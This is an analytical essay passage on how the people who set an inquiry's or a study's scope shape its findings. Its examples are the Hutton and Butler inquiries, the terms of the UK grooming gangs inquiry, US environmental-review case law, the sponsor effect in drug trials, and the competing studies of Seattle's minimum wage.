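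Blair's government asked Lord Hutton, a senior judge, to investigate "the circumstances surrounding the death of Dr Kelly". In his January 2004 report, Hutton cleared the government of inserting intelligence it knew to be false and of a dishonourable plot to name Kelly. He called the BBC's accusation unfounded and its editorial system defective, but also criticised the Ministry of Defence for how it treated Kelly. The BBC's chairman, its director-general and the reporter resigned.

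Hutton decided that his terms of reference did not cover the quality of the intelligence. A week after he reported, the government announced a review by a committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service. Its terms covered the accuracy of the intelligence and how the government had used it. Butler's committee reported in July that some of the human sources had been unreliable and that the dossier had left out important warnings about how thin the evidence was. The committee said the 45-minute claim should not have appeared in that form. It found no deliberate distortion and blamed no individual.

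Hutton's report judged whether particular people had behaved badly, and the other judged whether a system had worked. Their findings are compatible, because a government can honestly publish intelligence that turns out to be poor. But a newspaper reader who took Hutton's report as a verdict on the dossier's reliability would have been misled for about six months, until the second report came out.

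The inquiries also differed in their methods and evidence. Hutton sat alone and questioned witnesses in public, while Butler and four colleagues worked mostly in private and had more evidence from Iraq that the weapons did not exist. The chairs also had some say over what their terms meant. Another judge might have read "circumstances" to include the quality of the intelligence, since the row that exposed Kelly was about that. Hutton also had to decide what "sexed up" meant. He accepted that the government could be said to have done this if the phrase meant strengthening the wording as far as the intelligence allowed. But he thought listeners would have taken it to mean using intelligence known to be false or unreliable, and he rejected the charge on that meaning.

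Butler's committee interpreted its terms of reference narrowly, concentrating on structures and procedures more than on individuals. The Conservative leader, Michael Howard, withdrew his party's support over this interpretation. The Liberal Democrats had already refused to take part because the terms left out the political decision to go to war. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, which had a much wider remit, later examined that decision. It began in 2009 and reported in 2016 that the invasion had not been a last resort and that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty.

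### The fight over the grooming gangs inquiry

In June 2025 Baroness Casey, a former senior official, completed a national audit of how British authorities had dealt with "grooming gangs", groups of men who sexually exploited children. In many of the best-known cases, the men were of Pakistani heritage. Casey recommended a national inquiry, which the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had at first resisted. The government agreed to hold one, and people began arguing about its scope before it had a chair.

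In October 2025, several survivors resigned from the panel advising on the grooming gangs inquiry, saying officials wanted to extend it to child sexual abuse in general. One of them, Ellie-Ann Reynolds, told the New Statesman (2025) that survivors were under pressure to accept a remit that "downplayed the racial and religious motivations behind our abuse". The safeguarding minister, Jess Phillips, told Parliament that claims of widening or dilution were false. According to GB News' *Grooming survivor panel asked if inquiry should look 'beyond rape gangs'*, the panel had received a question about a wider scope among several "questions for reflection" before a meeting. That doesn't show the government had decided to widen the inquiry, but it makes the survivors' alarm easier to understand.

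Survivors disagreed about whether Phillips should resign. The Justice Gap reported that four would not return unless she resigned, while another five would stay only if she remained. Both candidates for chair withdrew.

These survivors feared that the government would make the inquiry too broad, although commissioners are more often accused of asking too little. An inquiry into every kind of child abuse might spend most of its three years on families, schools and churches, leaving little time to examine why police dismissed these girls. GB News' *Labour and Tory MP demand answers on grooming gangs inquiry scope* reports that a Labour and a Conservative MP made the same argument for a tight focus, pointing to the sprawling scope of an earlier national inquiry into child sexual abuse.

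The government appointed Baroness Longfield, a former children's commissioner, as chair in December 2025 and published draft terms limited to grooming gangs. This time critics found them too narrow. In *Inquiry dodges Islam’s crucial role in grooming gangs scandal*, written for the campaign group Christian Concern, Dieppe pointed out that the draft required the inquiry to examine how ethnicity, religion or culture had affected the authorities' response, but on the abuse itself required it only to "consider the background" of perpetrators and victims. Dieppe believes that Islamic doctrine encouraged the abuse, a claim that needs much more evidence than a list of doctrines. But he read the clause correctly, and an inquiry could have complied with it without saying why the offenders did it.

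The consultation on the draft drew over 25,000 online responses, according to a summary of the Home Affairs Committee's *Letter from the Home Secretary relating to the Terms of Reference* (2026). In March 2026 Longfield asked for changes, and the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, accepted them in full. The table compares the Home Office's draft (*Independent Inquiry into Grooming Gangs*) with its final version (*Terms of reference*, 2026).

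| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, religion and culture | Their role in the response, plus the background of those involved | Their role in both the abuse and the response |
| Period | From January 2000 to the inquiry's start | From January 1996 to March 2029 |
| Listed questions for local investigations | The inquiry "may" consider them | The inquiry "must" consider them |
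| Bodies it may examine | A fixed list of ten kinds | Fifteen kinds, including religious institutions and inspectorates, and the panel can add more |
| Criteria for choosing areas | Agreed between government and inquiry | Published by the inquiry |
| Plan of what to deliver | The chair reports it to the home secretary | The chair and panel agree it with the home secretary |
| Money and time | £65 million, three years | The same |

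Most of the changes moved power from the minister to the chair, or obliged the inquiry to answer something it could previously have avoided. The changes in the last two rows have the opposite effect. The inquiry has more to cover on the same budget, so it will have to leave more out, and the home secretary now has to agree to the plan that determines what is left out.

The final terms require the inquiry to look at ethnicity, religion and culture, but leave the answer partly open. One clause requires the panel to examine "the role of" these factors, which assumes they had one, while another requires it to consider "whether" they played a role. The Independent Inquiry into Grooming Gangs (2026) also uses "whether" in its announcement, where it says that previous reviews chose not to address these questions. That claim is too sweeping, because Casey's audit did discuss them. Under the terms,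 the inquiry "should" also take account of new research on the same factors commissioned by the Home Office, so part of its evidence may come through a research contract of the kind Page's students studied.

The choice of places may matter as much as the wording. In June 2026 the inquiry named Oldham, Bradford and Keighley, and London for its first local investigations. It chose them partly because of victims' testimony, evidence of harm, unresolved concerns and public attention, according to Eastern Eye's *Child sexual exploitation inquiry to start hearings in Oldham, Bradford and London* (2026). In September it added Wales and Birmingham, according to Hits Radio's *Grooming gangs inquiry expanded to Wales and Birmingham*. Choosing places this way is a sensible way to find out what went wrong in the worst places, but it can't show how common such failures were nationally.

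Nobody yet knows how the new terms will affect the findings. According to the Home Office's *New funding to help child sexual abuse survivors in Oldham and Bradford*, the first public hearings are due on 14 December 2026 and the final report is due by the end of March 2029.

### Purpose and need in American environmental law

The National Environmental Policy Act, which became law in 1970, requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of any major action likely to affect the environment significantly before they take or approve it. The study, called an environmental impact statement, must compare the proposal with reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing. The agency first writes a short account of the project's "purpose and need", and may then reject as unreasonable any alternative that doesn't meet it.

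Suppose a highway agency wants to widen a road between two towns. A railway or a bus lane might also get people between the towns faster, so both deserve study if that is the project's stated purpose. But if the stated purpose is to add lanes, the agency will compare only ways of adding lanes, and even a perfect study of those won't show whether a bus lane would have done less damage.

In an environmental review, the law requires the kind of comparison described in the previous section. The agency may still choose the most harmful option, as long as it has studied the harm properly. But opponents can sue if they think the purpose was too narrow, which an academic with a government contract or a survivor on an advisory panel ordinarily cannot do.

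Judges have disagreed about how closely to review an agency's definition of its goal. In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991), an air-freight company, Burlington Air Express, wanted to move its hub from Fort Wayne, Indiana, to Toledo, Ohio. Toledo's port authority applied to expand the airport there. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defined its goal as helping to launch a new cargo hub in Toledo to benefit the local economy. It then examined only two options in detail: approving the expansion and doing nothing. People living near the airport sued, arguing that the FAA should have considered other airports.

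A federal appeals court ruled for the FAA on that point. Clarence Thomas, then a judge on that court, wrote that an agency may not define its goals so narrowly that only one option can meet them, which would make the review "a foreordained formality". It also may not define them so broadly that it would have to study an endless list of options. Within those limits, judges should defer to the agency, and the agency should give weight to what the applicant wants. Thomas argued that Congress had left the siting of airports to the market, not to a central planning agency.

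Judge James Buckley dissented in part, objecting that the FAA had taken Burlington's word that other airports were unsuitable. His objection matters because the two parties behind the project had different goals. The port authority wanted jobs in Toledo, so it had no use for a hub in another state. Burlington needed a hub somewhere in the Midwest. By adopting the port authority's goal, the FAA ruled out Burlington's other options before comparing any noise levels.

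A different appeals court reached the opposite result in *Simmons v. US Army Corps of Engineers* (1997). The city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam a creek to make a reservoir that would supply the city and a neighbouring water district. The Corps, which had to approve the dam, defined the purpose as supplying both from a single source. The court held that this was unlawful because the real purpose was to get water to two groups of users, and the Corps had never considered whether two smaller sources could do it. The court warned that an agency could evade the law by contriving "a purpose so slender" that it excluded competing alternatives by definition.

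The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. In *Simmons*, the Corps had written a means of supplying water, the "single source", into the goal. In *Busey*, building in Toledo was at least one applicant's actual goal. A judge can ask whether a stated purpose describes an end or only the applicant's preferred way of reaching it, without knowing anything about reservoirs or aircraft noise. The test won't settle every case, since an applicant can always claim to want its preferred method for its own sake.

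### How much deference an agency should get

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court held that courts should give agencies substantial deference over what an environmental review covers. A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The federal railway regulator approved it after a review of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court threw out the approval because the review had not examined closely enough the extra drilling the line would encourage and the refining of the oil at the far end. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0.

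Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of the eight, said that the regulator had to study the railway but not separate projects that others might build or run. He wrote that agencies must make many choices about a review's breadth and depth, and that courts should accept them within "a broad zone of reasonableness". A flawed review, he added, need not stop a project. Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues agreed with the result for a narrower reason, that the regulator had no authority to reject the railway because of what people would do with the oil.

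The case concerned which effects to study, and the wording of the purpose was not in dispute. But Kavanaugh's reasoning also expressly covers an agency's choices about feasible alternatives, so it will probably help agencies defend their stated purposes.

He argues for deference partly because court challenges cause delay. Any review leaves something out, and opponents with a good lawyer can always find it. If judges send the review back to the agency each time, reviews become longer and slower, and some projects are abandoned as a result, though nobody has shown that they are harmful. Agencies also know their own powers and subject better than judges do. It makes little sense to require a railway regulator to spend months studying refineries that it can't regulate.

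However, the people with the most influence over the question often want the project built. An applicant supplies much of the information about what the project needs, and since 2023 the law has let it prepare the impact statement itself under the agency's supervision. The law mostly requires the agency to compare options and never requires it to choose the greener one, so an agency that can decide what to compare has little left to comply with. In the Utah case, the drilling was closely tied to the line, whose purpose was to carry oil out of the basin.

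Judicial deference to agencies is easier to defend when they choose which effects to study than when they choose which alternatives to compare. An agency that leaves refineries out of its review of a railway still tells the public how the railway will affect the land it crosses, and another body may review the refineries. But if the agency defines the purpose so narrowly that only one project qualifies, no other body is likely to make the missing comparison. A resident who thinks the purpose is too narrow can still say so when the agency asks for comments, but a judge is now less likely to make the agency redo the review.

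## Whether sponsors get favourable results by choosing the question

A drug company that pays for a trial usually chooses the rival treatment, the doses, the patients and the outcome to be measured. Medicine is the best field for studying whether such choices help the company, because thousands of trials address similar questions and most reports disclose who paid. Researchers call the tendency of studies to favour their funders the sponsor effect.

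### How large the sponsor effect is

The best-known measurement comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. The review includes 75 papers, each comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Together, the papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

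| Sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means favourable results were 27% more common in sponsored studies. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a treatment, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The estimate for harms is too uncertain to show a difference.

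Lundh's team also checked whether sponsored studies were worse run. They compared "risk of bias", meaning features of a study's conduct that could distort its result, such as letting doctors guess which drug a patient will get. Sponsored studies did no worse on randomisation, follow-up or reporting the outcomes they had planned to report. They did better at blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received what. The flaws covered by these standard quality checks therefore don't explain the sponsor effect, but the checks don't cover the choice of question.

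The reviewers conclude that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results. This claim is stronger than their evidence supports, because they compared studies that companies had chosen to fund with studies that others had chosen to fund. Nobody assigns sponsors to drug trials at random, though researchers did something similar with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

The journal version of the review, by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, uses the same searches, which ended in 2015. More recent figures are consistent with the review. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 heavily cited trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Doctors may cite successful trials more often, so both percentages are probably higher than for trials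 in general.

One recent analysis of heart and circulation trials, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, found no link between industry involvement and the size of a treatment's effect. But only 12% of its trials had no industry funding, so the analysis could easily have missed a link.

### Drugs that beat each other

A sponsor effect is easier to see when two companies test the same pair of drugs. For *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues took 30 abstracts of trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs with one another and were funded at least partly by the maker of one of them. They hid the drug names and doses and asked two doctors which drug each abstract favoured. The doctors judged that 27 of the 30 favoured the sponsor's drug.

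The favoured drug often changed with the sponsor. Five reports of trials sponsored by Lilly, which makes olanzapine, favoured it over risperidone, while three reports of trials sponsored by Janssen, which makes risperidone, favoured risperidone. The doctors who rated the reports saw only the abstracts, so their ratings reflect the wording as well as the data.

Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, examined the results of 192 trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. In each trial, they labelled one drug, usually the newer statin, the "test drug". Among the 95 trials that disclosed industry funding, those paid for by the test drug's maker had about 20 times the odds of a result favouring that drug.

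The figure of 20 is a ratio of odds, so it doesn't mean such a result was 20 times as likely. Suppose one in five trials funded by other companies favoured the test drug, which is odds of one to four. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of five to one, or five trials in six. The estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 4 to 93, but even the low end is a large effect.

Bero and colleagues found no clear difference in results between industry-funded trials as a group and all other trials. This makes sense if each company's trials favour its own drug over its rivals', because the effects cancel out in the average. Comparing industry-funded with independent research can therefore miss a sponsor effect that is obvious once the analyst knows which company funded each trial.

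### An honest trial with too low a dose

A company can get a favourable result without misconduct. In an invented example, two painkillers, A and B, each relieve pain in 60% of patients at full dose and 45% at half dose. The maker of A pays for a trial in which 400 patients take A at full dose and 400 take B at half dose.

The researchers randomise properly, keep everyone blind to the treatment and publish everything. If the results match the true rates, A helps 240 patients and B helps 180. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 22, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The maker of B then runs the same trial with the doses swapped, and B comes out 15 percentage points ahead.

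Both trials would pass a risk-of-bias check. But a doctor who can prescribe both drugs at full dose needs a comparison at full dose, where the difference is zero. The half-dose trial would be more useful if doctors in practice gave B only at half dose, perhaps because a full dose upsets the stomach.

Heres and colleagues describe choices like this in real trials. By the mid-1990s, studies suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day and that higher doses caused more movement problems without working better. Several later trials still allowed up to 12 milligrams. Janssen, which makes risperidone, tested it at 2 to 6 milligrams in some trials, while its competitors consistently used higher doses. Some trials capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams, below its most effective dose of 20.

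The choice of patients can have a similar effect. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer drugs were tested against it. Researchers seldom reported whether they had excluded people risperidone had already failed to help, who would probably do badly on it again.

Heres and colleagues call most of the problems subtle, do not accuse sponsors of trying to mislead, and say there is no proof that any of the choices changed a result. Many trials followed the dose range in the manufacturer's package insert. To prove that the choice of dose changed a result, someone would have to run the same trial again with a fairer dose.

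A later analysis that pooled 78 of these studies, *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, offers some indirect evidence that dose matters. Clozapine, an older drug, was more effective than risperidone when the clozapine dose was above 400 milligrams a day. Heres and colleagues had criticised several trials for using average clozapine doses below that level. High-dose and low-dose trials may differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't replace rerunning a trial with only the dose changed. The pooled studies also found olanzapine more effective than risperidone and three other drugs, so some of the results in favour of Lilly's drug olanzapine probably reflected a real advantage.

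### Four explanations for the same pattern

A company may get favourable results because it chooses questions likely to produce them, but there are at least three other explanations, and each predicts something the others don't.

| Explanation | What would set it apart |
|---|---|
| The sponsor chooses a helpful question | The gap disappears once trials use the same comparator, dose, patients and outcome |
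| The sponsor publishes only good results | The gap disappears once unpublished trials are counted |
| The write-up contains spin, meaning a kinder account than the data support | Conclusions favour the sponsor more than results do |
| The sponsor backs drugs that are likely to win | The same drug wins whoever pays |

The most innocent explanation is that companies know their own drugs well and have little reason to pay for a trial they expect to lose. But olanzapine and risperidone cannot each be better than the other for the same patients and purpose, so this can't explain why the winner changed with the sponsor. It may explain more of the gap in trials against placebo, where no competitor has a reason to fund the opposite trial.

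Spin clearly exists. In Lundh's Cochrane review, conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies. A separate Cochrane review found that systematic reviews, which pool earlier research, were about twice as likely to reach favourable conclusions when written by people with financial conflicts of interest (a risk ratio of 1.98), although their results were no different. Only two studies compared the results, so that last finding could easily be wrong. Spin can't be the whole explanation, because Lundh's review also found a difference between the results of sponsored studies and those of other studies.

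The most useful evidence on selective publication comes from the economist Tamar Oostrom, who compared trials of psychiatric drugs. Many researchers have tested the same antidepressants on similar patients, so she could find trials that differed only in who funded them. She told Drug Discovery News that "most of the effect" of funding on results "arises from publication bias". She had no reliable data on side effects and could not rule out that some sponsors had manipulated results.

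Her finding is weaker evidence about the choice of question than it may seem, because she deliberately looked at trials that asked the same thing. That removes most of the advantage a company could gain by asking something else. Lundh's team found no difference in selective reporting, but they checked whether published studies had left out planned outcomes, which can't detect unpublished trials.

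The evidence on choice of question is more scattered. A 2006 overview, cited in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, found that most industry-funded trials compared a company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same one. None of those comparisons can show that a competitor's drug is better. Companies can also choose to measure an outcome on which they expect their drug to do better. For example, the maker of a drug known to cause little weight gain can measure weight gain against a drug known to cause a lot, and report the difference accurately.

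*The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* comes closer to testing this. Biologics are drugs made from living cells. Of the industry-funded trials, 85% had a positive main result, compared with 67% of the rest. The difference was statistically significant overall, but not among trials against another drug (85% and 71%) or among trials against a placebo or nothing (89% and 80%). This is consistent with the comparator explaining part of the gap. But gaps of 14 and 9 points remained, and the 37 trials with no declared industry funding were too few to show much once divided into groups.

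Sponsors who choose a favourable design don't always get a favourable result. In *Assessing the Justification, Funding, Success, and Survival Outcomes of Randomized Noninferiority Trials*, Gyawali, Tessema and colleagues (2019) studied 23 cancer drug trials that set out to show only that a treatment was not much worse than an existing one. That can be reasonable if the new drug is cheaper or gentler. Industry-funded trials more often lacked such a justification, but they were no more likely to succeed.

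All four explanations probably contribute. There are clear examples of the choice of question favouring sponsors, and this explanation is consistent with the reversals between rival companies' results, but nobody has measured how much of the overall pattern it accounts for. Measuring this would require several trials of the same drugs, some with questions written by sponsors and others with questions written by outsiders, with every result published.

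### How a sponsor can shift a field

In the invented painkiller trial, a company designed the comparison. It could get a similar result without designing anything, by paying researchers who already use a method that suits it to do more work. Holman and Bruner (2017) call this industrial selection in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*.

Their main example is a class of drugs that suppress arrhythmias, or irregular heartbeats. Cardiologists knew in the late 1970s that arrhythmias came before most heart attacks, and many hoped that suppressing them would save lives. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious, treated only high-risk patients and judged the drugs by deaths. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular. A regular heartbeat is a surrogate outcome, an easier measure that stands in for what patients care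 about. Measuring it took days or weeks, while measuring deaths took years and cost far more.

Companies funded researchers who used the surrogate. They published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on advisory panels, and their method became the default even for researchers without industry funding. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

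According to Holman and Bruner, Morganroth held the same views before and after industry paid him. Industry-funded researchers also helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. The companies had shifted the field by choosing whom to fund.

Holman and Bruner then simulated a community of 20 honest scientists whose methods vary. A company gives extra money to those whose methods make its drug look good. Scientists learn from each other's data, and newcomers tend to learn their methods from whoever does the most research. In the simulations, the company's money made the community less likely to settle on the better treatment.

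This simplified version of the model uses invented numbers. Five of 20 researchers judge a drug by its effect on heartbeat and 15 by its effect on survival. The drug appears to succeed in 55% of patients by the heartbeat method and 45% by the survival method. Without treatment, the success rate is 50% by either method. Each researcher studies 75 patients a year until a company pays each heartbeat researcher to study 100 more. The last column shows the results after all 20 have retired and newcomers have adopted the two methods in proportion to the number of patients studied with each.

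| | No company money | Company money | One generation later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat researchers | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Patients they study, out of the total | 375 of 1,500 (25%) | 875 of 2,000 (44%) | 1,575 of 2,400 (66%) |
| Drug's average success rate in all the data | 47.5% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

The drug ends up looking better than no treatment, although no researcher changed methods or misreported a patient's results. Public money could make this worse if, for example, a government agency gave grants to everyone who studied more than 100 patients a year, because only the heartbeat researchers would qualify. Holman and Bruner found the same problem in simulations where a public funder rewarded productivity. It helped if the funder ignored company-funded work when judging applicants.

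The model works only if researchers already disagree somewhat about methods, because otherwise the company has no basis for choosing among them. It also assumes the company knows which researchers' methods favour it. A real company would have to learn that from past results, which seems feasible but slower.

A sponsor can also influence which results people hear about without interfering in the research. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) modelled this on the tobacco industry, which promoted favourable studies for decades. In their model, a treatment that works 55% of the time competes with one that works 50% of the time. By chance, about 26% of ten-patient studies of the better treatment will make it look like the worse one. A company that runs 100 such studies can truthfully report the 26 or so that favour the worse treatment and withhold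 the rest. A single study of 1,000 patients would almost never produce a misleading result.

Weatherall and colleagues found that policymakers could become nearly certain of the wrong answer while scientists agreed on the right one, even when a company shared only other people's genuine results. Sharing those results was cheaper than paying for new studies and often more effective. Policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists and when studies were large.

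Neither model measures how often this happens, because the modellers chose the conditions. But the models show that a body of evidence can be biased even when every researcher is honest, so a field can't rule out the problem by checking researchers' integrity.

### Questions nobody pays to ask

Weatherall and colleagues also describe how the tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, a scientist who showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. His research was sound and could save lives, but it also helped cigarette makers by letting them point to another cause of the disease. They could benefit without influencing his findings, by favouring research on asbestos over research on smoking.

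Questions that sponsors don't choose are harder to study because they produce no results to compare. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2009) uses its title term for research "left unfunded, incomplete, or generally ignored" that social movements or civil society groups often consider worth doing. For example, a residents' group might want to know how a factory's emissions affect children's lungs and find that nobody has studied it. *Risk, innovation and ignorance production in the field of reproductive biomedicine* adds that when research on a technology is neglected in this way, there is often much more industry-funded research supporting that technology's safety.

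The definition covers only research that someone wants, so it excludes questions nobody has asked. But campaigners can be wrong about what deserves study. If nobody has studied a factory's emissions, that is a reason to consider a study, not evidence that the emissions are harmful.

A scoping review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues mapped the research on whether companies influence what gets studied, without pooling the results into one estimate. Of the 36 articles it found, 19 compared research topics by funder and showed that industry favours products and activities it can sell (University of Sydney, 2018). Another seven used companies' internal documents, and ten used surveys or interviews.

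In Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion*, Fabbri said that medical companies tend to fund work on drugs and devices. Food companies tend to fund studies of single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, more than studies of whole diets. In an earlier study of projects sponsored by the food industry, Fabbri found that 40% concerned lack of exercise and 10% concerned highly processed food.

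Those numbers show what companies pay for, but not whether other topics went unstudied as a result. A food company's exercise research might add to what public bodies fund, in which case nothing is lost. It does harm if it draws researchers away from other work or if no one else pays for studies of processed food. The internal documents are better evidence because they show companies trying to reshape whole fields around topics that helped them in court or in policy debates. However, such documents often become public through lawsuits, so they may come mostly from the worst offenders.

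*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites some studies that found industry partnerships skewed academic research towards private needs and others that found no significant skew. It also notes that surveys and interviews may miss outside influence on researchers' choice of topic, because the researchers may not notice it themselves.

### How much applies outside drug trials

The sponsor effect also appears outside drug trials. In the review *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?*, every study sponsored by a drug company found that company's own statin to be good value, including against competing statins. Such studies depend on many assumptions about prices, patients and the years ahead, so a sponsor has more choices than in a trial. In nutrition, the effect may be much smaller. One analysis cited in *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in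 Clinical Nutrition Research* found only 3.2% more positive findings in industry-funded research.

So the risk ratio of 1.27 can't be assumed to hold for government evaluations or AI tests. Even the direction of the effect can change with what the sponsor needs. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies and found that those without industry money reported larger benefits. One possible reason is that overly optimistic animal results can lead a company to waste money on human trials. It may therefore want accurate results when making that decision, even if it wants flattering ones when persuading somebody else. Even so, 18 of 19 sponsored animal studies reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 others.

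Drug research also has competitors who pay for opposing trials, and without them the reversals between olanzapine and risperidone would never have been discovered. A transport department that evaluates its own speed limit has no such competitor. AI developers compete, but each largely controls outside access to its own unreleased models, so gaps in what the tests cover may go unchallenged.

Heres and colleagues suggest a remedy that doesn't require a second trial. Before a study begins, the sponsor could ask the competing drug's manufacturer, which knows that drug best, to recommend its dose. A transport department could similarly ask opponents of the speed limit which towns and outcomes they would accept as a fair comparison. The department could refuse a request it thought unreasonable, but it would have to explain why, and readers would learn that it could have chosen another question.

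## What happens to a limited finding in public debate

A report can state its scope clearly and still be cited as evidence for a much wider claim. Politicians and journalists often have room for only a sentence about a study, and they tend to leave out which workers, products or months it covered. Sometimes the researchers have already left those details out of their own summary.

### Two studies of Seattle's minimum wage

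In June 2014 Seattle passed a law to raise its minimum wage to $15 an hour in steps. The top rate, for large employers, rose from $9.47 to $11 in April 2015 and to $13 in January 2016. The city helped fund a University of Washington team to study the law's effects. In 2017 the team showed City Hall an early draft of a paper with findings unfavorable to the law.

The mayor's office asked Michael Reich, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, to review the draft, according to HeraldNet's *Dueling studies renew debate over Seattle's $15 minimum wage*. Supporters of higher minimum wages often cited Reich's work. On 20 June 2017, the law's third anniversary, he and two colleagues published their own study, and the Washington team's paper followed six days later.

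The Berkeley study, *Seattle's Minimum Wage Experience 2015-16* (Reich, Allegretto and Godoey, 2017), covered restaurants and other food services. The Washington study, *Minimum Wage Increases, Wages, and Low-Wage Employment* (Jardim, Long and colleagues, 2017), covered low-paid jobs across industries. Both compared Seattle with a "synthetic" Seattle, a weighted mix of other places whose trends had closely matched the city's before the law.

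| | Berkeley | University of Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Everyone in food services, whatever their pay | People in jobs paying under $19 an hour |
| Firms | All, including chains | Mostly firms with a single site |
| Outcomes | Number of jobs and average weekly pay | Hours, hourly wages, jobs and total pay |
| Compared with | Counties across the United States | Other parts of Washington State |
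| Data with the $13 rate in force | Three months | Nine months |
| Main result | Pay rose about 1% for each 10% rise in the minimum, with no detectable change in jobs | Hours fell about 9% and hourly wages rose about 3% |

Working 9% fewer hours at 3% higher wages cuts a person's earnings by about 6% (0.91 × 1.03 ≈ 0.94). MPR News' *Opponents of $15 minimum wage get new ammunition with Seattle study* (2017) reported that the average low-paid employee lost $179 a month through shorter hours and gained $54 through higher wages, a net loss of $125.

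It is hard to say who commissioned each study. The mayor's spokesman said that the city had not funded the Washington team's June paper, but in the paper the team thanks the city for funding its research. Whether or not that money influenced the team, the paper's findings were unfavourable to the city. The Berkeley report's front page originally said it had been "prepared at the request of the Office of the Mayor of Seattle". That line was later missing from the online version, according to Seattle Weekly's *Emails Show Mayor's Office and Berkeley Economist Coordinated Release*. Reich said the city paid nothing for the report, although it had paid his research centre for a literature review in 2014.

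### What each side made of its study

The mayor's office announced that the law had raised wages for low-paid workers "without any negative impacts on employment". The announcement omitted that the finding covered only food services. It also presented an effect that could not be distinguished from zero as no effect, which is a stronger claim.

Reich and colleagues had themselves partly generalised the finding beyond restaurants. They wrote in their summary that minimum wages of up to $13 raised pay "for low-paid workers without causing disemployment", and returned to restaurants only in the following sentences. Their reason was that food services employ so many minimum-wage workers that any job losses should show up there first. But they also warned that Seattle was a single case and that its strong labour market might have supported employment. Reich then told reporters that the results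 should give more confidence to other places with $15 laws, according to HeraldNet's *Study*. His data covered only one quarter with a $13 minimum and none with a $15 minimum.

Emails obtained by Seattle Weekly show that Reich, the mayor's staff and a public relations firm planned the release together. A group that campaigns for higher minimum wages paid the firm. One of the mayor's advisers asked Reich to delay his criticism of the Washington paper so that the good news would not "serve as a teaser" for it. Nothing in the emails suggests that anyone altered the data or the findings. The academics surveyed about British government contracts met most interference when drafting reports, but here the mayor's office concentrated on timing and publicity.

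Opponents of the law were just as quick to generalize from the Washington result. Senator Ted Cruz cited it as an example of how "liberal policies" meant to help the poor end up hurting them. A Washington Examiner headline said the increase had reduced low-wage income. When Minneapolis was about to vote on its own $15 minimum, MPR News presented the paper as new evidence for opponents there. A commentary in the Minnesota Star Tribune told the city to ignore the Washington report as "fatally flawed" and trust the one from Berkeley.

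The Washington paper, which made headlines for finding that the law cost low-paid workers $125 a month, had warned against much of this. It said that the results might not apply to smaller increases from a lower starting point, or to state and federal laws, because an employer can leave a city more easily than a state. It added that some jobs might have moved to the suburbs. It also cited earlier research by the same team, which followed experienced workers over time and suggested that their earnings had held steady or risen slightly. The paper therefore indicated that many low-paid workers had probably lost nothing.

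### Why the studies disagreed

The two teams disagree less when they ask the same question. When the Washington team counted restaurant jobs at all wage levels, as Reich had done, it found no effect. It found larger losses when it counted only low-paid restaurant jobs, and when it measured hours instead of jobs.

Each side took this as support. The Washington team argued that earlier researchers had missed job losses because they lacked data on hourly wages, and so mixed low-paid waiters with well-paid managers. But Reich argued in his memo to the mayor's office, *UC Berkeley and the UW reports* (Reich, 2017), that if the number of restaurant jobs paying under $19 an hour fell but the total did not, restaurants had raised pay without cutting jobs.

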